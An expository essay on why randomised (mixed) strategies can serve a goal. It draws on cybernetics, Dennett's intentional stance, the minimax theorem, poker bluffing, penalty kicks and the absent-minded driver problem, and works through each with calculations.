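# Purpose and predictability in games: why randomised strategies can serve a goal

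## Purpose, prediction and mixed strategies: the background

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. One of its basic concepts is the mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between plans at random, with fixed probabilities. Poker players who bluff on some weak hands and fold others do roughly this, as do tennis players who vary the side to which they serve.

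Mixed strategies seem to conflict with the common idea that purposeful behaviour is predictable. Someone who wants a thing and knows how to get it will normally take the steps that lead there, so an onlooker who knows what they want can foresee those steps. If an animal turns left or right with no pattern, the natural guess is that it is after nothing on either side. That guess easily leads to treating randomness as a sign of having no purpose. This idea took a definite form in a 1943 paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and a different form in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett from 1971 onwards.

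### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to classify the behaviour of any object, living or not, by what an outside observer can see. They considered only the changes an object produces in its surroundings and how these relate to the outside events that act on it, leaving aside its inner workings. They called behaviour active when the object supplies the energy for it, and passive when the energy comes directly from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. They then divided active behaviour into "purposeless (or random)" and purposeful.

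"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is the paper's example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Behaviour is purposeless if an observer does not interpret it as directed to a goal. A roulette wheel, for example, is "designed precisely for purposelessness". A clock runs in an orderly fashion, but its movement is not directed toward a final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so the attainment of a goal is not intrinsic to the gun.

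A clock is very easy to predict, yet it falls in the class that the three labelled "random" in brackets. Either the word means only "not aimed at anything" in their table, or the label does not fit one of their own examples. In either case, they did not hold that all orderly behaviour has a purpose. That leaves the claim that random behaviour is purposeless, which the example of the roulette wheel makes persuasive.

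Their own remarks limit how much one can read into the definition. They admitted that it was vague, but defended it with the example of voluntary action. A person who decides to lift a glass of water to the mouth selects a purpose, not the muscle contractions that achieve it. A purpose in this sense leaves much of the movement open. They also held that purposefulness is independent of causality, and that systems with and without a purpose are equally deterministic wherever determinism applies. So "random" in their classification does not mean "uncaused".

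In the paper, prediction is something the purposeful object does. Rosenblueth and colleagues singled out purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal corrects the movement as it goes on, and within that kind they singled out the predictive cases. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, runs to where the mouse is going to be, not to where it is. The interest in such cases had a military source. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of an unsuccessful attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate from tracking data to where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. In both cases the target simply has a path, and the pursuer works out how it continues. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not ask what the mouse should do given that the cat is forecasting its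 path, although the mouse has an obvious interest in making the forecast wrong.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on other grounds seven years later, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that under the paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly static object would be behaving if things moved around it, and that the paper doesn't define "correlation", the word on which its definition of a goal depends. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). In a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, a later history of feedback control, they describe a car following a man along a road to run him down, and ask what difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls. Their question is about machines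 and people, and has no bearing on whether a random act can have a purpose.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, approached the subject from the predictor's point of view. He imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to foresee its moves. The player could take the physical stance and apply the laws of nature to the machine's state, or take the design stance and follow the program step by step, assuming that the machine does not break down. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the day had become too complex for even their own designers to predict by either method. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means ascribing certain information and goals to the machine, assuming that it is rational, and working out its best move. The calculation does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or what it is made of.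 Ascribing a goal is justified because the predictions are right often enough to be useful.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*. He argued that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation, then which desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. In an example from the earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice.

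An obvious objection is that this attributes goals to too many things. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that nobody learns anything from this prediction, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. So predictability is not enough for him either, and ascribing a goal must also let the observer predict something they could not predict before.

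Dennett (1991) wrote in *Real Patterns* that "where utter patternlessness or randomness prevails, nothing is predictable." He thought the success of our everyday talk of beliefs and wants depends on some order in behaviour that it can exploit. Together with the 1981 thesis, this seems to imply that a system whose behaviour was completely random would have no beliefs or goals, since ascribing them would predict nothing. That conclusion is close to the bracket in the 1943 table, although Rosenblueth and colleagues asked whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as aimed at something, while Dennett asked whether that interpretation helps to predict it. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on much the same idea.

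Dennett never asked for exact prediction. He wrote that his procedure yields a single decision in many instances but not in all. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. The intentional stance may fail to identify the move the player will choose and still rule out most of the others. It is notoriously bad at predicting a stock trader's exact trades, but may be very good at predicting that the trader will not buy utilities today. In 1971 he had also written that the method gives poor results when the goals and information the predictor ascribes do "not dictate any one best move". In the same paper he said that game theory inescapably uses the intentional stance because it assumes rational players. He thought its predictions about actual people succeed because evolution has made people good at playing games.

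### Matching pennies

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for that player. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which it matters whether an opponent can predict you. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show the coins together. If the faces match, Even keeps both pennies. If they differ, Odd keeps both. Each cell of the table gives Even's payoff and then Odd's.

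| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, because one player gains whatever the other loses. Games with this property are called zero-sum games.

A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies one move for every situation the player may face. For chess such a plan would be extremely long, but a single round of matching pennies has only two pure strategies, "heads" and "tails". A player using a mixed strategy chooses among the pure strategies with fixed probabilities, for instance heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A pure strategy is the special case in which one plan has probability 1. Since chance now affects the result, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

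Suppose Even always shows heads and Odd knows it. Odd can show heads and lose a penny, or show tails and win one. Tails is Odd's best response, meaning a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing, so Even loses every round. If Odd knows the plan, Even also loses every round by always showing tails. The same is true of more complicated plans, such as alternating, or showing heads on prime-numbered rounds and tails on the others. In all these cases, Even has a clear goal and pursues it by a consistent method.

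Odd has the same problem as Even. If both show heads, Odd would do better with tails. If Odd switches to tails, Even would do better with tails too. Once both show tails, Odd would do better with heads, and then so would Even. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

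Matching pennies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player shows heads with probability ½. Even's expected payoff from heads is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the payoff from tails is also 0. The same is true for Odd, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is the game's only equilibrium. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

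An observer would have difficulty applying the 1943 classification to the game in this table. Even's goal is for the two coins to match, which is a clear example of a definite correlation with another object. But if Even follows the equilibrium strategy by tossing a fair coin, the resulting series of heads and tails has no more pattern than the reds and blacks of a roulette wheel.

### Move, probabilities and outcome

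Part of the difficulty is that "predictable" can apply to different things within one game: Even's next move (heads or tails), the probabilities with which Even's rule produces each face, or the outcome. The outcome can mean who wins a particular round or how much each player has won after many rounds.

One of these can be predictable when another is not. If Even tosses a fair coin each round, Odd will guess the move right only half the time, even if Even announces the probabilities. The outcome of a single round is just as uncertain, but over a thousand rounds Even's average result will almost certainly lie within a tenth of a penny of zero, whatever Odd does. If Even instead shows heads with probability 0.6, Odd still cannot be sure of any one move. But an Odd who knows the probabilities can exploit them by showing tails every time, winning six rounds in ten and a fifth of a penny per round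 on average.

An outcome can also be easy to predict when the moves leading to it are not. Dennett illustrates this in *True Believers*. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and an eavesdropper learns from her side of the conversation that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. But the eavesdropper can't predict the turns, the braking or the traffic, because the husband's purpose determines very little about the journey except where it ends.

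Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it and what they know. Even knows which face of the covered penny is up, but Odd does not. A programmer who could trace every step of a chess program would know its reply in advance, while its opponent can only ask which moves would be good. Dennett took this to an extreme by imagining Martian physicists who could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers without supposing that the stockbroker wants anything. He thought they would still miss something real, because countless other finger movements would have placed the same order. In 1971 he had held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's attempts to predict it. By 1981 he had added that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works when they do is an objective fact.

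Dennett remarked in passing that a chess computer with a radium "randomizer" would be unpredictable even from the physical stance, because its moves would depend on quantum events. Matching pennies requires less, since Even needs only that Odd cannot tell which way up the penny is when choosing.

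## What the theory of zero-sum games proves

In matching pennies, heads and tails are interchangeable, so flipping a fair coin is the obvious way to hide a choice. Most contests lack this symmetry. A footballer taking a penalty usually shoots better to one side, and the goalkeeper may know which. *Why Be Random?*, by the philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), describes a keeper facing a kicker who has gone right three times in a row. The keeper expects right again. But the kicker may foresee this and go left, so perhaps the keeper should dive left, unless the kicker has foreseen that too. The keeper has no good reason to stop at any particular step in this reasoning.

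The mathematician John von Neumann avoided this regress by asking how good a result each player can secure whatever the opponent does. A strategy's guarantee is the lowest expected payoff it can yield against any opponent. The lecture notes *Game Theory (Part 15)* explain that it makes sense to prepare for the worst because, in a zero-sum game, an opponent who pursues their own interest will push your payoff as low as they can.

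### A penalty kick in numbers

Suppose the kicker scores with the probabilities below, which are invented. Left and right mean the same side of the goal for both players.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Kick right** | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The kicker wants a high chance of a goal and the keeper wants a low one. If the keeper's payoff is minus the chance of a goal, the game is zero-sum. The kicker is better at shooting right, scoring 70 per cent of the time on that side when the keeper guesses correctly, compared with 50 per cent on the left.

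A kicker who always goes left can be sure of only 0.5, since the keeper may always dive left. One who always goes right can be sure of 0.7, which is therefore the best guarantee from a pure strategy.

Now let the kicker go left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The chance of a goal is

- 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p if the keeper dives left,
- 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p if the keeper dives right.

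If the keeper also randomises, the chance of a goal is an average of these two figures. It cannot be lower than the smaller one, so the smaller figure is the kicker's guarantee. As p rises from 0, the chance against a left dive falls and the chance against a right dive rises, so the guarantee is greatest where the two are equal. Setting 0.9 − 0.4p = 0.7 + 0.2p gives p = 1/3, and the chance of a goal is then 23/30, or about 0.767, against either dive. Sending one ball in three to the weaker side raises the guarantee by almost seven percentage points.

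The keeper can do the same calculation. If the keeper dives left with probability q, a kick to the left scores with probability 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.4q, and a kick to the right scores with probability 0.9q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.2q. These are the kicker's two equations again, because the table is symmetrical, so q is also 1/3. A keeper who dives left one time in three concedes a goal with probability 0.767 wherever the kicker aims. No strategy can therefore guarantee the kicker more than 0.767, because every strategy scores with that probability against this keeper.

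### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"), proved that the two players' guarantees meet like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs how he reached this result. He used *Gesellschaftsspiel* for games as different as roulette, baccarat, chess and bridge, and reduced them all to one form, in which each player picks a complete plan without knowing the other's, and chance events such as the deal of the cards enter only through expected payoffs.

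The first player's payoff is g(x, y) when the first player picks plan x and the second picks plan y. Von Neumann supposed, contrary to the rules of the game, that the second player knows x and replies with the y that makes g smallest. The first player should then pick the x for which this minimum is largest, which secures maxₓ min_y g(x, y). By the same reasoning, the second player can hold the first down to min_y maxₓ g(x, y). In the penalty game these two numbers are 0.70 and 0.90, and the difference of 0.20 is the advantage of choosing second. A keeper who could wait until the ball had left the kicker's foot would concede 0.70 against the best kick, compared with 0.90 for one who dived too early.

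Von Neumann closed the gap by allowing mixed strategies, which in Kjeldsen's account a player carries out by drawing the number of a plan from an urn. If the first player's probabilities are p₁, p₂, … and the second player's are q₁, q₂, …, the first player's expected payoff is

h(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ g(i, j),

and the minimax theorem states that

max_p min_q h(p, q) = min_q max_p h(p, q).

The number on both sides is the value of the game. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines it as a number v such that player 1 can guarantee receiving at least v and player 2 can guarantee paying at most v. Strategies that achieve this are called optimal. A pair of optimal strategies, one for each player, forms an equilibrium because neither player can improve on v while the other plays optimally. Some games have several optimal strategies, but any optimal strategy of one player gives v against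 any optimal strategy of the other, so neither has to guess which one the other picked.

According to Kjeldsen, other historians have said little more about the 1928 proof than that it is very difficult. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, contains a simpler one. This proof starts from a theorem of algebra about tables of numbers. For any payoff table, either the first player has a mix with an expected payoff of zero or more against every plan of the second player, or the second player has a mix that holds the first to zero or less whatever plan the first picks, or both. So zero cannot lie strictly between the most the first player can guarantee and the least to which the second can hold the first. Subtracting a number w from every payoff lowers both amounts by w, so the same argument shows that w cannot lie strictly between them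 either. Since this is true of every number w, the two amounts are equal.

The result was far from obvious in advance. The French mathematician Émile Borel had defined mixed strategies for symmetric games in 1921. He asked whether a player could always find a mix that gave an even chance of winning whatever the opponent did. He showed that such a mix exists with three pure strategies and, two years later, with five, but he expected that it would not always exist with many more. By 1926 he had left the question open. If his first guess had been right, an observant enough opponent could exploit any mix in some games.

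Borel wrote more than once about the advantage of being the better psychologist, and another historian, Luca Dell'Aglio, traced Borel's doubts to that idea. Kjeldsen disagrees. In the cases Borel worked out, he was looking for a strategy that protects a player from a losing position even if the opponent discovers the strategy. Against such a strategy, it doesn't matter who is the better psychologist.

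The theorem applies to a narrow range of games. *Game Theory (Part 15)* says that finding an equilibrium by maximising the worst case works for two-player zero-sum games but not for most others. In 1928 von Neumann could not prove a comparable result for three or more players. Some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value.

### Publishing the mix

When the plan is a mix, von Neumann's supposition that the opponent finds it out means that the opponent learns only the probability of each move. Suppose the kicker truthfully announces before the match that each penalty will go left with probability one third, and the keeper believes it. Diving left and diving right both still concede a goal with probability 0.767, so the announcement doesn't help the keeper.

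If the keeper knew the result of each draw from the urn, the keeper would concede 0.5 goals per kick on a third of the kicks and 0.7 on the others, or 0.633 on average. The kicker has to hide only the results of the draws. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, a later paper on the meaning of mixed strategies, attributes a "classical concealment role of mixing" to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

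The mix also makes the results easier to predict, even though it makes each kick harder to predict. If the kicker always goes right, the scoring rate can be anything from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on what the keeper does. With the one-third mix, each kick has a 0.767 chance of going in whichever way the keeper dives, so in 1,000 kicks the kicker will score between 740 and 794 goals about 95 per cent of the time. An observer who knew the table and that the kicker wanted goals could work out both the kicker's probabilities and the approximate number of goals.

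### The indifference property

Both of the keeper's dives do equally well against the kicker's optimal mix, and both of the kicker's shots do equally well against the keeper's. This is an example of the indifference property. In any equilibrium, every move that a player makes with positive probability has the same expected payoff, and no unused move has a higher one. To see why, suppose that a player makes move B with positive probability, but move A has a higher expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. The expected payoff of a mix is a weighted average of the payoffs of its moves, so the player could raise it by shifting B's probability to A. The original mix would then not be a best response, and the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

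A player who gets better at something may therefore do it less. Suppose the kicker practises shooting left and now scores 95 per cent of the time, instead of 90, when the keeper dives the wrong way. The other three figures stay the same. Diving right is now riskier for the keeper, so the kicker has to make it more attractive by kicking right more often. The equation becomes 0.9 − 0.4p = 0.7 + 0.25p, which gives p ≈ 0.31, so the kicker goes left slightly less often than before. The practice still raises the scoring rate, to about 0.777, and the keeper now has to dive left 38 per cent of the time instead of 33.

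A kicker who does not use the equilibrium probabilities gives the keeper a chance to save more shots. This is true even if, as some writers object, the kicker has no reason to randomise because both shots are equally good in equilibrium.

### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than at equilibrium. For the kicker, this is 0.767 minus the strategy's guarantee.

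| Kicks to the left | Scoring rate, keeper dives left | Scoring rate, keeper dives right | Guarantee | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| One in three | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0 |
| One in two | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.267 |

A kicker who tosses a fair coin is exactly as exploitable as one who always goes right. The coin makes the next kick as hard to predict as possible, but it sends too many kicks to the weaker side, which a keeper can exploit by always diving left. Icard remarks that if your adversary in rock-paper-scissors will learn your probabilities before choosing, the more random your strategy is, the better you can expect to do. This is true because none of the three moves is stronger than the others. In the penalty game, extra randomness helps the kicker only until a third of the kicks go left.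 A kicker who sends more than half of them left has a lower guarantee than one who always goes right.

### Bluffing

A poker player has private information to protect as well as a choice to make. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Chris Ferguson, a poker professional, and Tom Ferguson, a mathematician, analyse a simple case they call Basic Endgame. Two players are left in the last round of betting, and one of them, the bettor, knows whether their own hand will win or lose. In an example from five-card stud, the bettor shows a five, six, seven and eight, and the opponent shows a pair of kings. The bettor wins if the hidden fifth card is a four or a nine and loses otherwise.

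Suppose the pot contains 1 unit, and the bettor can either check or bet 1 more. If the bettor checks, the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1, after which the better hand takes everything. The bettor should always bet a winning hand, because checking earns the pot and betting earns at least that. The decision is harder with a losing hand. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold to every bet. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, and losing hands are common enough, the opponent can profit by calling every time.

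Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins 2 (the pot and the bettor's stake) if the bet was a bluff and loses 1 if it was not. Calling therefore yields 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 on average, and folding yields 0. The opponent is indifferent when x = 1/3. If fewer than a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent does best to fold every time, and if more than a third are, to call every time.

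Let c be the probability that the opponent calls. A bettor with a losing hand gets nothing by checking. By bluffing, the bettor wins the pot of 1 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, for an average of (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. This is zero, the same as checking, when c = 1/2. So in equilibrium a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time.

Suppose half of the bettor's hands are winners. For a third of the bets to be bluffs, the bettor has to bluff with half of the losing hands. If we count the pot as belonging to neither player yet, a bettor who never bluffs is guaranteed an average of only 0.5 per hand, because the opponent can fold to every bet. A bettor who always bluffs is also guaranteed only 0.5, because the opponent can call every time, and the bettor wins 2 on half the hands and loses 1 on the other half. The equilibrium mix guarantees an average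 of 0.75 per hand.

The extra money comes from the winning hands. Because some bets are bluffs, the opponent has to call half the time, so a winning hand earns 1.5 on average instead of 1. The bluffs themselves earn an average of zero against this opponent, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that bluffing gained the bettor nothing.

How often to bluff and call depends on the size of the bet. Under Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas, a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call two-thirds of the time if the bet is half the pot. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives an example with a bet the size of the pot and a bettor who appears to have the winning hand with probability 0.25. The bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six, so a third of the bets are bluffs.

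Ferguson and Ferguson also show that hidden information doesn't always require mixing. With a pot-sized bet, both players mix only if the bettor's chance of holding a winning hand is below two-thirds. Above that, the bettor can bet with every hand, because bluffs still make up less than a third of the bets and the opponent's best reply is to fold every time, so both equilibrium strategies are pure. When mixing is required, the bettor must not give the hand away in other ways. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that it is dangerous to let the size of the bet depend on whether the hand is good, and they mention that hesitation and nervousness, which the model leaves out, can also reveal the hand.

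### Why chess needs no randomising

In chess, the players move in turn and each can see everything that has happened so far, which makes it a game of perfect information. In every finite zero-sum game of this kind, both players have an optimal pure strategy. The proof works backwards from the end. When only one move remains, the player to move picks the best available result, which fixes the position's value. One move earlier, the player to move chooses among positions whose values are now known. Repeating this step leads back to the opening position. A list of the best move in every position is a pure strategy, and it secures the value of the game even against an opponent who has read the list.

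It follows that in chess, which is finite because of its draw rules, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which of these is true. Mathematicians were studying the question before von Neumann. *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics* (Kuhn and Tucker, 1958) cites Ernst Zermelo's paper on applying set theory to chess, from the 1912 International Congress of Mathematicians.

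In the penalty game, the kicker benefits from randomising only if the keeper has to commit to a side before seeing the kick. If the keeper could see the ball's direction before diving, it would become a game of perfect information, and the kicker should go right every time and score 0.70. Any kick to the left would score only 0.5, so mixing would make the result worse. A chess player always sees the opponent's move before answering it, so the best reply is the same whether or not the move was a surprise.

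This result applies to optimal play, which nobody has achieved in chess. A player with weaknesses may have good reason to vary the opening so that opponents cannot prepare for it.

### Successive moves must be independent

A player keeps the guarantee over a series of rounds by making a new random draw in each one. A kicker who repeats the cycle left, right, right uses the correct proportions, but a keeper who notices the cycle can predict every kick. The scoring rate then falls to 0.633, below the 0.70 the kicker could get by always going right.

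Even a slight regularity can remove the whole advantage of mixing. Suppose the kicker never goes left twice in a row, and after each kick to the right tosses a fair coin to choose the next side. In the long run, one kick in three still goes left. But after a kick to the left, the keeper knows the next one will go right, and concedes a goal with probability only 0.70. After a kick to the right, the next is equally likely to go either way, so the keeper dives left and again concedes with probability 0.70.

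Poker players can easily make the same mistake. Poker1's *Game theory simplified*, an advice article for players, describes someone who calculates that they should bluff one time in ten and so bluffs exactly once in every ten opportunities. An opponent who has counted eight opportunities without a bluff can expect one in the next two, and calls. The player should instead decide each opportunity separately, with a one-in-ten chance of bluffing. They will then sometimes bluff twice in a row, and about one in eight stretches of twenty opportunities will contain no bluff.

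### Profit forgone against weak opponents

An equilibrium mix protects a player but gains little from the opponent's mistakes. If the keeper dives left every time, the kicker's best response is to go right every time and score 0.90, but the one-third mix still scores 0.767. The loss is smaller when the keeper's error is smaller. Against a keeper who dives left half the time, always going right scores 0.80, about 0.033 more than the mix.

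Kjeldsen mentions the criticism that von Neumann's solution is too defensive, because it gives a player the best result for the worst case. Icard adds that if you believe your opponent's probabilities differ from the equilibrium, your own equilibrium mix will generally be suboptimal. But a player who departs from the mix to exploit a weakness takes a risk. A kicker who always goes right lowers the guarantee to 0.70, and a keeper who notices, or who was only pretending to favour the left, can hold the kicker to that figure. For this reason Icard describes randomising as a good safety strategy against an adversary who may be shrewder than you are.

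An optimal strategy gains from some mistakes, namely moves that the opponent would never make in equilibrium. If the bettor in the poker game checks with a certain winner, they take 1 from the pot instead of an average of 1.5, and the opponent benefits without changing strategy. The opponent can even punish some mistakes at no risk. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler about a bettor who could bet the whole pot but bets less. If the bet is half the pot, the opponent can call with any probability from two-thirds to one and keep the full guarantee. If the probability is strictly between those two values, the opponent does better than they could against optimal play, whatever hand the bettor holds.

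## Randomising when nobody is trying to predict you

The kicker and the poker bettor randomise because an opponent would profit from foreseeing their moves. Icard argues that agents with limited memory can gain from randomising even without such an opponent, and even if they can work out the best course of action without effort. This would be an exception to the argument that randomising gains nothing when there is no such opponent, since the expected payoff of a mix is an average and the best plan in the mix must do at least as well. The best-known example is a driver who cannot keep track of motorway exits.

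### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes someone sitting in a bar and planning the drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one they will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

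The driver therefore has only two pure strategies, "always exit" (payoff 0) and "always continue" (payoff 1). Neither leads home, because getting home requires a different move at each exit.

Now suppose the driver makes a random draw at every exit and continues with probability p. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending at the motel is p², so the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The payoff is highest at p = 2/3.

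| Chance of continuing at each exit | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A driver who follows the best rule ends up in the disastrous area on a third of trips. The rule is still the best one because the payoffs already reflect how much the driver minds each result.

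The driver only needs a rule that can produce different moves at two exits that look the same. The draws don't have to be secret, because a passenger who could foresee every one would do the driver no harm.

### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise by choosing a complete plan at random before the game, which is a mixed strategy, or by making a separate draw at each decision point, which is a behavioural strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that these are equivalent for players with perfect recall, who never forget what they have done or learned. As the theorem is stated in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026), such a player can replace any strategy of either kind with one of the other kind without changing the probability of any possible course of the game.

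To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, a player can make all the draws in advance and write the results down as a plan. The driver could do this in the bar and get the list "continue, exit", but couldn't follow it on the road without knowing which line applies. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a mixed strategy requires the player to coordinate moves made at different points, and that takes memory. By making a draw in the bar, the driver can only choose between "always exit" and "always continue", so the average payoff is never more than 1.

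Only some kinds of forgetting make randomising worthwhile. Piccione and Rubinstein prove John Isbell's 1957 result that, in a decision problem with one player, a behavioural strategy can beat every pure strategy only if the player may face the same situation twice in one play without knowing it. If each situation can arise only once, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the moves available in that situation. The player can then put all the probability on the best move without losing anything, and repeating this for every situation produces a pure strategy. The driver uses the same p twice, so the payoff contains p² and can be highest at a value of p between 0 and 1.

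Keeping count of the exits would solve the driver's problem. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that players who know how many moves have been made can always tell an earlier point from a later one. With that knowledge, the driver would take the second exit every time and receive a payoff of 4.

Icard gives a more everyday case. A driver passes 35 stop signs at empty junctions. Each sign has a 10 per cent chance of being watched by a patrol officer, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping wears out the car at a growing rate, so K stops cost 1.1 to the power K in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but the driver has to keep count to follow it. For a driver who can't remember earlier signs, always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping has an expected cost of 70. Skipping each sign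 with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to about 27.4, which recovers about 70 per cent of what the driver loses by not counting.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's interpretation of the "forgetful player" as an organisation that gives the same simple instructions to many agents. Zheng and colleagues list current uses of games with forgetful players, including simplified versions of large games, teams that act as one player, and systems designed to protect privacy by keeping little data.

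### Reconsidering at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's problem a paradox because the best plan made in the bar can look wrong on the road. Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off seems to give an average payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. The driver has learned nothing new, since they were certain to reach an exit, yet they now want to change the plan.

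The conflict remains when the driver can randomise. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, and so, on reaching an exit, assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. If the driver then chooses a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, 1/3 seems best. The only probability the driver would not want to change on reaching an exit is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

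Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. If the driver takes it as given that they turn off at the other exit with probability 1/3, turning off and continuing are each worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) surveyed the replies and found that most supported turning off with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced that this was the only reasonable way to think at an exit, although their first paper had called it obvious that one should commit to the best plan made in advance.

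Both rules, 2/3 and 4/9, involve randomising. A more serious doubt is whether the driver has any way to do this, which Piccione and Rubinstein said was "not at all obvious". For simple tasks, Icard suggests randomising by checking whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or an even number.

### A guesser with two states

Icard's main example is about learning. Someone repeatedly flips a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, with each equally likely at the start. After every flip, a machine guesses which coin it is. The machine has only two memory states, one for each guess, so it carries over only its current guess to the next flip.

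A deterministic machine can start by guessing 99 and switch permanently to 90 at the first tails. This works for a while, since the 90 coin lands tails ten times as often. But the 99 coin also lands tails eventually, and the machine then guesses wrongly for ever. Its accuracy is about 68 per cent after 100 flips and 57 per cent after 200, and keeps falling towards one half. After about 240 flips, a machine that uses only the latest flip does better, but it is right only 54.5 per cent of the time.

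In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) developed the theory of the best machines for such problems. The best two-state machine differs from the deterministic one only in that, while it is guessing 90, each heads sends it back to guessing 99 with a probability of about 0.03. Its accuracy settles at about 77 per cent and stays there however long the flipping continues.

The gain comes from how long the machine keeps each guess. With the 99 coin, it guesses correctly for about 100 flips on average before a tails makes it switch, and it returns to the right guess about 30 flips later, so it is right for about 100 of every 130 flips. With the 90 coin, it guesses wrongly for about 10 flips until a tails arrives, then correctly for about 33, so it is right for about 33 of every 43. Both fractions are about 77 per cent.

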